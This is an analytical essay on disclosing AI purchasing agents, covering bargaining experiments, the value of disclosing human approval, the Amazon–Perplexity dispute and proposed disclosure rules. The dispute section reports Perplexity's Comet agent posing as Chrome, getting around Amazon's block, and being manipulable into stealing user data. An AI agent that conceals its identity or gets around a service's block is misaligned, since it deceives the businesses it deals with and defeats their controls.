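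Suppose a mistaken small order would cost the furniture maker €400, and a €3 phone call to the hotel would always reveal the mistake. If 2% of the agent's orders are wrong, the maker loses an average of €8 an order by not calling, so it should call. If a careful manager has cut the share of wrong orders to 0.4%, the average loss is €1.60 and the call isn't worth making. If a careless manager has cut it only to 1.7%, the average loss is €6.80 and the maker should still call.

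A well-calibrated maker skips the call only when the hotel's manager is careful. If it skips both calls because both orders were marked "approved", it is falsely reassured and loses an extra €3.80 on each order from the careless hotel.

A surcharge is harder to classify. Adding €8 to an unapproved order could be calibration, since it covers the expected loss, but adding €80 would mostly be a penalty. Researchers can tell calibration from a penalty only if they know the real risk. In the bargaining study, the labels made no difference to how people played, so the 18% was a penalty. Godazgar and colleagues can't say whether participants cared less about an AI's earnings or wrongly expected it to settle for less.

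### Bots before language models

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a similar bias in 2019 with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Participants played with a person or a bot, and the researchers told some the truth about their partner and others the opposite. Bots that passed as people were better than real people at getting their partners to cooperate. The bots lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot, and the bias persisted even as the bots kept cooperating.

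Disclosure can have a much larger effect on sales. Luo and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from either a financial company's employees or its chatbot. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient employees did. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%. But people have good reasons to end an automated sales call quickly, and a furniture maker has much less reason to turn away an AI agent that is placing an order.

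Disclosure can also help a company keep customers. In the experiments in *Trust me, I'm a bot*, when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, customers who knew it was a bot were more likely to stay, perhaps because they had lowered their expectations to match what a bot can do. But when the service mattered a lot to customers, disclosure reduced their trust, which made them less likely to stay.

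In 2016, Celso de Melo and colleagues offered one explanation for the penalty. In economic games, their participants envied machines as much as they envied people, but felt much less guilt about exploiting machines. In experiments the same researchers published in 2018, participants who programmed an agent to bargain for them made fairer offers than those who bargained directly, perhaps because setting rules in advance made them think about the other side.

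A supplier may be wrong to expect a hotel's agent to be greedier than its manager. But some suspicion may be justified, since Köbis and colleagues found in 2025 that delegating to AI can make people more dishonest.

### When a language model decides for someone

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, come closer to the hotel's case. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five two-player games. In some of them ChatGPT took over one player's decision, and that player still received the resulting winnings or losses. The other players behaved differently when they knew this:

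| What participants did | Partner decided | ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt, where it pays only if both do | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most common option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both with nothing | 4.81 | 4.53 |

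Each participant gave one answer for a human decision and another for ChatGPT's, and seeing the two cases side by side may have encouraged participants to distinguish between them. Adapting ChatGPT to the partner's own preferences, taken from seven personality questions, did not remove the loss.

The penalty disappeared when participants knew only that ChatGPT might be deciding. They expected others to use it often, yet treated their partners about as well as partners they knew were human. The hotel could therefore expect better treatment if it wrote "we sometimes use AI" in its terms than if it labelled each order. Some participants seem to have anticipated this, because they delegated 41% of decisions to ChatGPT when nobody would know and 38% when the other player would.

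Telling people that somebody benefits from the agent's earnings may help, depending on who makes the offer. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people in Osaka bargained over 100 points. One group played with other people. A second played with GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody. In the third, GPT-5.4's points could determine what a participant was paid.

Participants' opening offers averaged 41.7 points to people, 38.2 to the model that earned for nobody and 38.3 to the model that might earn for someone. The possible human beneficiary made participants more likely to accept the model's opening offers, but not more generous in their own. They accepted 97.7% of the model's opening offers when a person might benefit and 86.2% when nobody would, although almost all of these offers were for 40 points in both groups. The acceptance rate between people was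 88.5%.

With only 26 people in each group, these figures are less certain than those from the larger studies. Participants were also told only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so they had to work out that the model's points might go to someone else. But Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, also found that people were willing to give up more money when an algorithm's earnings benefited a human. If the same holds in business, naming the Hotel Miramar might make the furniture maker more willing to accept the agent's price without improving the maker's own quote.

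People also judge the same offer differently when it comes from a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US how socially appropriate various splits of money were. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so their ratings reflected what they thought others would find acceptable. They rated offers from a language model acting for a person as less appropriate than the same offers from the person, and rejecting them as more appropriate. They did not object more when the model was the one rejecting an offer. The hotel's agent might therefore turn down an expensive quote without giving offence, but a low offer could look worse from the agent than from the manager.

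The penalty affects generosity and helpfulness more than trust. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies comparing people's responses to machines and to equally capable humans. People were clearly less generous and helpful towards machines, by 0.65 standard deviations across nine studies. Their willingness to rely on the partner hardly differed, at 0.02 standard deviations across 18 studies. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, so most of the machines were simpler than today's agents. Effects also vary widely around the average, as the drop in trust from 74% to 62% in the ChatGPT experiment suggests.

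People may also object to more detail in an agent's message. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed 169 people messages containing private information, sent either by a person or by that person's AI agent. Participants accepted fewer identifying details when the agent sent the message. The messages covered subjects such as a friend's traumatic experience, so the finding probably matters little when an agent puts a hotel's name on an order, but it could matter when an agent contacts ten sofa shops for a private customer.

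### When the notice mentions a human

*More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest field test of a notice about the people behind an AI. The researchers worked with a telecommunications company whose website had a chat assistant called "Lisa, an automated chatbot". Employees answered when the software's confidence in its answer was too low, which happened at least once in 60.8% of chats. Before the experiment, the company had not told customers that employees wrote some of the replies.

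The researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four groups. One group read at the start that if Lisa didn't know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message and give you an answer". A second learned that an employee was involved only when one stepped in. The third received both notices, and the fourth received neither.

Customers who received only the opening notice wrote 8.75 words per message, compared with 7.12 among those who received neither notice. Employees had to answer them 39% more often, partly because the software handled longer sentences poorly. Across the groups, opening notices also made customers more likely to ask for an employee, though few did, and made their messages slightly more negative. The notices did not change how often the company solved customers' problems. Disclosure raised the cost of the human help by an estimated 38% to 70%. A modern language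 model would handle long sentences easily, so much of this cost may have disappeared since the 2019 experiment.

A second experiment involved no employees. The software announced a human colleague, paused for 50 seconds and then sent a prepared answer. Participants still wrote more like they would to a person, because they wanted to make a good impression on the colleague. So mentioning a human can change behaviour even when there isn't one. But Gnewuch and colleagues didn't measure whether customers checked the answers less carefully, so the results don't show whether a furniture maker would skip its phone call because a manager had approved the order.

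### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which some people dealing with an AI agent learn that a person supervises it or approved its decision, while others learn only that it is an AI. False reassurance is a plausible risk, but nobody seems to have measured it in this setting.

A researcher could test it with people who handle orders for small firms. Each participant would process 30 orders for custom furniture. For each order, they would set a price, decide whether to ask for a deposit and choose whether to pay for a phone call that reveals any mistake. Building a wrong order would cost them real money. Different groups would see different notices:

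| Group | Notice on each order |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | "An AI agent sent this order." |
| C | "An AI agent sent this order for the Hotel Miramar." |
| D | The notice in C, plus "Our bookkeeper reviews its orders every Friday." |
| E | The notice in C, plus "Our manager approved this order." |
| F | The notice in E, plus the share of planted mistakes the manager catches |

The researcher would set the real share of wrong orders separately from the notice. In groups A to D, it would be 2%. In groups E and F, half the participants would deal with a careful manager who catches 80% of mistakes, and half with a careless one who catches 14%.

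If group B charged more than group A for equally risky orders, the difference would be a penalty. Comparing C with B would show whether naming the hotel reduces it. If participants with a careless manager in group E made far fewer calls than group C, they would be falsely reassured, since the risk is almost the same. Supervision could falsely reassure group D too, because a review on Friday comes too late for an order that the workshop starts on Tuesday. In group F, well-calibrated participants would call less often when the manager catches 80% of mistakes than when she catches 14%.

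The researcher would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in calls from 60% to 50% of participants. With E and F each split in two, there would be eight groups, or about 3,100 people, which is more than in the bargaining study but fewer than in the chatbot trial.

### From strangers to regular customers

Many of these experiments used one-off games between strangers, whereas a furniture maker may supply the same hotel for years. Godazgar and colleagues kept each group together for ten rounds and found little evidence that the penalty changed. But their estimates are consistent with anything from a fall of about 11 pence over the ten rounds, which is most of the penalty, to a rise of about 4 pence. The ten rounds also took at most 20 minutes, and participants were anonymous and had no reputation to protect.

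It may also be harder for an agent than for a person to regain trust after a mistake. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment in *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants were more willing to restore trust in a partner they believed was human than in one they believed was a language model. If a hotel's agent orders the wrong chairs, the supplier might wait longer before delivering on credit again than if the manager had made the mistake.

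When people choose their partners, experience can lead them to prefer an AI agent even when they know what it is. Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 975 participants, in which bots built on a language model behaved more generously than people. When the bots' identity was hidden, participants often credited people with the bots' good behaviour. Disclosure made the bots less popular at first, but it gradually helped participants learn what each kind of partner was like, and they came to choose bots more often than they chose people.

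The label may matter less when people respond mainly to what a whole group does. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and a bot played ten rounds of a game in which each could contribute to a common pot. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the bot's label did not. However, participants saw only combined contributions, so they could not easily blame or reward the bot. The result may not apply where people can see what each party did, as when a furniture maker knows which customer paid late.

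Rewards and punishments may help too. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which they reduced bias against partners that people took for machines. Businesses have many ways to reward and punish each other. The maker can give a reliable hotel 60 days to pay and demand cash from an unreliable one, and a hotel that gets poor quotes can buy elsewhere.

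The 18% loss is therefore a poor forecast of what the hotel would pay. It comes from games in which players divide a pot with no market price, whereas a maker that raises the price of its €90 chair by 18%, to about €106, will lose the order if a competitor sells a similar one for €90. A penalty seems more likely in custom work, where prices are hard to compare, or in the form of deposits and slow replies. The games are probably more like a first order from an unknown agent than the fiftieth order from a hotel that has always paid.

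The penalty can also hurt the business that imposes it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (*Choose Your Agent*, 2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with an AI delegate available in one of their games. The delegates proposed better trades than people did, and players who were not using one gained 21.6% more from trading. If purchasing agents turn out to be equally good trading partners, a maker that avoids them will lose profitable orders. If orders were labelled as coming from agents or people, the maker could compare how many of its last 50 orders from each ended in a dispute.

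## Is there a right to know how closely an agent is supervised?

Suppose a law required the hotel to tell the furniture maker whether a person had approved the order for 40 chairs. The argument for such a duty needs four premises:

1. The maker's sensible choice, for instance whether to check the order before buying timber, depends on whether a person approved it.
2. The maker can't find this out alone.
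3. The hotel can state it truthfully at low cost.
4. No lesser measure would protect the maker as well.

The same argument applies to other facts about oversight, such as how often the bookkeeper reviews the agent's purchases, but approval is the easiest to put numbers on.

### What it is worth to know about approval

Suppose the maker loses €1,000 each time a hotel disowns an order. A thorough check costs €20 in staff time and always prevents the loss. Hotels disown 1% of the orders that a person approved and 5% of the others.

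If a person has approved half of all orders but the maker can't tell which, the average risk is 3%. Building without a check would cost the maker an average of €30 an order, so it checks every order for €20 each. If it knows which orders a person approved, it can skip the check on those, accept an expected loss of €10 on each, and spend €20 on each of the others. Its average cost then falls to €15 an order.

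The saving depends on how common approval is:

| Share of orders with approval | Lowest average cost without knowing | Average cost when the maker knows | Saving per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 (check everything) | €19 | €1 |
| 50% | €20 (check everything) | €15 | €5 |
| 75% | €20 (checking everything or nothing costs the same) | €12.50 | €7.50 |
| 90% | €14 (check nothing) | €11 | €3 |

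The saving disappears if the hotel has to pay for the chairs whether or not anyone approved them, because the maker then has no loss to prevent and no reason to check. The objection that liability is enough is therefore mostly right for a solvent hotel with a known address. Even if collecting the money took €200 worth of the owner's time, the expected loss on an unapproved order would be €10, still less than the cost of a check.

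The saving also disappears if approval doesn't lower the risk. Even a reduction from 5% to 3% wouldn't be enough, because a €20 check is worthwhile whenever the risk of losing €1,000 is above 2%.

Liability is a much weaker answer when the principal is bankrupt or untraceable, or when money can't repair the harm. Someone who trusts a wrong medical message may die before a court can award damages.

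### What a recipient can find out alone

An order rarely reveals whether a person approved it, or even whether software sent it. Loosemore (2026) writes in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, that when an agent works in its user's browser, a website may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the user. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour can sometimes detect automation, but it can't reliably show what the user allowed.

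The maker can ring the hotel and ask, but one line in the order would take less of both the maker's and the manager's time. In other cases, the recipient may have no way to ask. The Philadelphia police couldn't have replied to the false tip, and a patient who gets a message from her clinic at night may find nobody there to answer the phone.

### What a truthful statement costs

If the hotel's software records approvals, it can add "a person approved this order" or "no person approved this order" to every message with very little effort. It takes more work if the manager usually approves purchases by calling across the lobby, since someone then has to write each approval down.

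Greater harm may come from what the statement reveals. If the hotel tells its suppliers that nobody looks at bills under €5,000, a fraudster who hears of it will send an invoice for €4,900. Knowing a buyer's budget can help a supplier raise its price, and the time of an approval might show that a private customer was shopping at three in the morning. A yes-or-no answer about one order avoids most of these problems because it leaves out the approver's name, the time and the limit.

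The statement may also be false. Using the same invented numbers, with half of all orders approved, suppose one in five unapproved orders is labelled "approved". A maker that trusts the labels then pays an average of €18 an order instead of €15. If one in three unapproved orders is mislabelled, the maker pays €20, the same as if it had ignored the labels and checked every order. Above that share, the maker pays more by trusting the labels than by checking everything.

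A legal duty to disclose supervision could reduce false statements by punishing them, but it could also encourage worthless approvals, because the easiest way to make "approved" true is to have someone click through a list of orders every morning.

People may also stop reading the notices. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn about chemicals that can cause cancer or birth defects, and the warnings are so common that many people ignore them. If nearly every order carried a notice about an AI agent, the workshop's staff might ignore those too. A field that the maker's ordering software can read would be more useful, because the software could hold back large unapproved orders even if no one read the notice.

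### The comparison with human employees

The argument for a duty seems to require too much, because it would also cover human employees. An unsupervised trainee might have written a letter from the hotel, and the maker would be safer if it knew. But firms generally don't have to reveal which employee reviewed a letter, or whether anyone did. Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser, defends its shopping agent with a similar comparison. Customer Experience Dive quotes it as accusing Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant or an employee".

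The comparison is a good argument against making the hotel name its reviewer. The maker wants to know whether someone looked at the order. A name would add little to that and would expose an employee to complaints.

The comparison with a trainee is less convincing on whether anyone looked at the order at all. A trainee who writes "40 chairs" has probably walked through the dining room and might wonder why a hotel with six broken chairs needs so many. She can also lose her job over a careless order. A supplier could therefore assume that someone had given a firm's letter some attention, without the firm having to say so. An agent can send the same letter without any human attention. Its mistakes also spread further. A trainee who misreads one inventory sends one wrong order, while a faulty update to an agent that 500 hotels use could cause 500 wrong orders overnight.

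People sometimes disclose that they haven't reviewed something sent in their name. Some doctors and executives mark their letters "dictated but not read" to warn the reader that they haven't checked what the typist wrote. They do this without naming the typist or explaining how their office works. An agent that told a supplier "No person approved this order" would disclose about as much.

### Measures short of a duty

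A law could require the hotel to answer honestly when a supplier asks about approval, without making it volunteer the information. Hotels would then have to answer only the suppliers who care. Utah's law already works this way for consumers who ask whether they are dealing with AI. But people ask only if they suspect that software might be involved and have time to wait for an answer.

Competition could also produce disclosure without a law. If the maker adds the cost of its €20 check to its prices, a hotel whose manager approves every order has a reason to say so and ask for a discount. Makers will then become more suspicious of orders that come without such a statement, which gives the next most careful hotel a reason to disclose its approvals too. Economists call this unravelling. It requires statements that suppliers can believe, such as signed approvals. It works best between businesses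 that can reward each other, and less well for a patient, who can't offer her clinic a discount for having a nurse read her message.

A furniture maker can ask questions, refuse an order or demand a deposit, so it has a weaker claim to compulsory disclosure than someone who has to accept whatever the agent's principal decides to tell them.

### The argument from respect

A separate argument is that anyone asked for their time, trust or consent may reasonably ask whether a person is behind the request. They are entitled to an answer even if it wouldn't prevent a loss or change what they do.

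In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) make a closely related argument about medicine in sub-Saharan Africa. They focus on AI systems that analyse a patient's data and produce a diagnosis or triage decision without any required human review. They argue that informed consent means patients understand what is being done to them and how, so a patient's right to know about the AI, refuse it or seek human review extends principles that doctors already accept.

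Brown and Yamoah give the example of CAD4TB, software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. In an early study in Tanzania, it gave a random patient with tuberculosis a higher score than a random patient without it 84% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Clinics can use it where they have no one trained to read the images. According to Brown and Yamoah, nobody tells these patients that software read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and the patients have no formal way to ask for a human check.

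A right to human review would be expensive where there are hardly any radiologists, and without the software a scan may not be read at all. Telling the patient whether a radiologist checked her scan takes only a sentence, but she may need more explanation to understand what that means. Brown and Yamoah note that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand these systems.

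The argument from respect is strongest when people give more than they are paid for. The volunteers who maintain matplotlib had reserved an easy task for human newcomers, and their code reviews also help newcomers learn. The argument is weaker for the furniture maker, which sells chairs for a living and may not care who reads its invoice.

Respect also calls for different information. A customer who writes three pages to an airline after a death in the family probably cares much more about whether a person will read them than about whether someone approved the airline's first message, since a manager can approve an e-mail and never look at the replies.

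### When disclosure leads to exclusion: Amazon and Perplexity

Even if all four premises are true, recipients might use the information to block agents. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows that this is a realistic risk.

Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) writes in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that the conflict began in November 2024, when Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own. Perplexity stopped after Amazon objected. In August 2025, Amazon discovered that Perplexity's Comet was shopping in customers' own accounts while presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, according to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

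Amazon had some good reasons to want identification. Security researchers had shown that attackers could manipulate Comet into stealing its user's data, and Amazon had to spend money tracing what the agent was doing. But Kaba also wants transparency so that a service can "monitor AI agents and restrict conduct that degrades the customer shopping experience". Amazon could use that standard to restrict a safe agent. One of Kaba's complaints, for example, is that Comet didn't offer customers the option to add a product to an existing delivery.

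Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity counters that Amazon wants people to see its advertisements and sponsored results. Amazon also has a competing interest, since it offers its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and was testing a feature that buys products from other shops' websites, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. In August 2025, Amazon changed its robots.txt file to keep out AI bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

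Perplexity could expect Amazon to block its agent if the agent identified itself. Amazon had told the company before Comet's release that its AI products would not be welcome in the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The identifier that Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian hacking laws. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, vacated it on 4 August.

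The appeals court's decision depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the agent takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon, so the court concluded that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers and the agent is a tool. It also found that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, MediaPost, 2026).

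The ruling gives agents no general right to enter a shop. Ropes & Gray point out that the result might differ if the agent's provider contacted the shop from its own servers, and that websites can still enforce their terms of service as contracts.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent Muse the evening before. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. No later ruling in the Perplexity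 case seems to have become public by early December.

Amazon's published objections don't depend on whether users approve what Comet buys, so a statement about approval would probably not have changed its position. But a shop worried about mistaken purchases might be less likely to exclude an agent that provided such a statement, because the shop could accept approved orders and refuse the rest.

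The harm from excluding agents depends on who excludes them. If one furniture maker turns agents away, a hotel that uses an agent can buy its chairs from another. If Amazon does, its customers can't use their agents at a very large store. A law that makes agents identify themselves might therefore also need to make dominant platforms justify refusing them. Otherwise, the law would strengthen companies that sell competing agents.

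### Four possible rules

The simplest rule would require an agent to disclose only that it is an AI and whom it acts for, both of which the European Commission's guidelines require. These two facts rarely change from one message to the next, so software can attach them without a record of how a manager supervised each message. The recipient can also use the name to find someone who can answer further questions. Because the rule gives no credit for human approval, it doesn't encourage anyone to approve orders without reading them.

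A more demanding rule would add a statement about approval when the stakes are high or nobody can undo the action. The best argument for it is that it requires information only where a later payment is a poor remedy, and spares everyone else the paperwork. Deciding which actions count is hard. The hotel doesn't know how much one order matters to the workshop or when the maker will cut the timber, so the recipient is often better placed to choose the threshold.

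Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that organisations should admit only registered agents, so that someone can be held responsible for them. They write that today's technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They propose a registry that ties each agent to at least one legal person, and machine-readable legal terms that software checks each time the agent acts.

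A registry could work like number plates on cars. A pedestrian can report the number of a car that hit her without knowing the driver's name, and the driver doesn't have to show identification to everyone on the street. But unlike a number plate, an agent in its user's browser is hard to spot because it looks like the user. A shop that refuses unregistered agents would mostly turn away the ones that identify themselves as agents. Registration might also burden a student who builds an agent at home. And the furniture maker couldn't tell from an agent's registration whether anyone had approved the chairs.

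Loosemore's proposal, called "Know Your Agent" like his briefing, relies less on what agents disclose. If an agent presents evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the service checks that evidence and keeps a record. For any consequential action, the service also applies its own protections, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These protections work even if the agent conceals what it is, and they would also catch human errors such as typing 400 instead of 40.

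One could go further and not rely on declarations at all. This would avoid a problem in Loosemore's scheme, whose checks turn away a declared agent without a valid signature but can let in one that passes for the customer. Stricter limits for declared agents create an incentive to hide that an agent is acting. Applying the same limits to everyone removes this incentive, but people who never use agents then have to go through the extra confirmations too.

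### Chairs, chest pain and an unwanted e-mail

The table applies each rule to the chair order, a clinic's reply to a patient and an e-mail that nobody asked for:

| Rule | Chair order | Medical triage message | Unsolicited e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the AI and its principal | The maker knows whom to ring | The patient knows that software replied | The reader knows who is behind it and can filter it out |
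| Also disclose approval when stakes are high | The maker knows whether a person agreed to buy these chairs | The patient knows whether a clinician approved the advice | Probably nothing more, since each reader risks only a few minutes |
| Admit only registered agents | The maker can trace the buyer | Little, since she knows which clinic she wrote to | Mail providers could reject other agents if they could recognise them |
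| Limit the action itself | A deposit, or a day to cancel before the maker cuts timber | Software passes dangerous symptoms to a nurse | A cap on how many messages one sender can send |

In the chair order, the hotel's name gives the maker most of the assurance it needs if the hotel is solvent and nearby. If the buyer is unknown, the maker can limit its risk. A deposit of €1,600, for instance, would cover its loss if it had to resell the chairs, whether or not anyone had approved the order. A statement about approval would still be useful if the buyer refused to pay a deposit or couldn't wait an extra day for the chairs.

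The medical message is different. Suppose a woman writes to her clinic at 10 p.m. about chest pain, and its agent replies, "This does not sound urgent. Please book an appointment for next week." She already knows the clinic's name, and a claim for damages would not help her that night. If the reply added, "No clinician has read your message. If the pain gets worse, call an ambulance," she would have a reason not to rely on the agent's assessment.

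Limits on the agent, such as software that sends every mention of chest pain to a nurse, would protect the patient better. But she depends on the clinic or a regulator to impose them, because Loosemore's checks are for services that receive other people's agents, and here the agent belongs to the service. Loosemore also doesn't know yet whether an approach that shows promise in payments will work in health care. Brown and Yamoah want a human override to be a structural requirement for medical agents, which would help patients who never read the notice.

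California has had a similar rule, AB 3030, since January 2025. Clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a human. They can omit the notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. As with the EU's exception for reviewed messages, a missing notice therefore suggests that a clinician checked the advice, but not how carefully.

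In the case of the unsolicited e-mail, suppose a market researcher's agent asks 10,000 furniture makers to answer five questions about their work. If 5% reply and each spends ten minutes on it, they give up about 83 hours in total. Sending the messages may have cost the researcher a few euros. A rule for high-stakes actions would not cover this case, because no single reader loses much. Naming the principal helps more, and EU law already prohibits marketing e-mails that conceal on whose behalf they were sent. But none of the four rules would tell the makers whether anyone will read their answers, which is what they would most want to know before replying.

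A cap on messages wouldn't help when many people send one each. Loosemore reports that one Dutch municipality received five times as many objections to property-tax valuations after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. These came from people using AI, not from agents acting alone. Even if every objection had named the homeowner and confirmed her approval, the municipality would have had just as many to answer.
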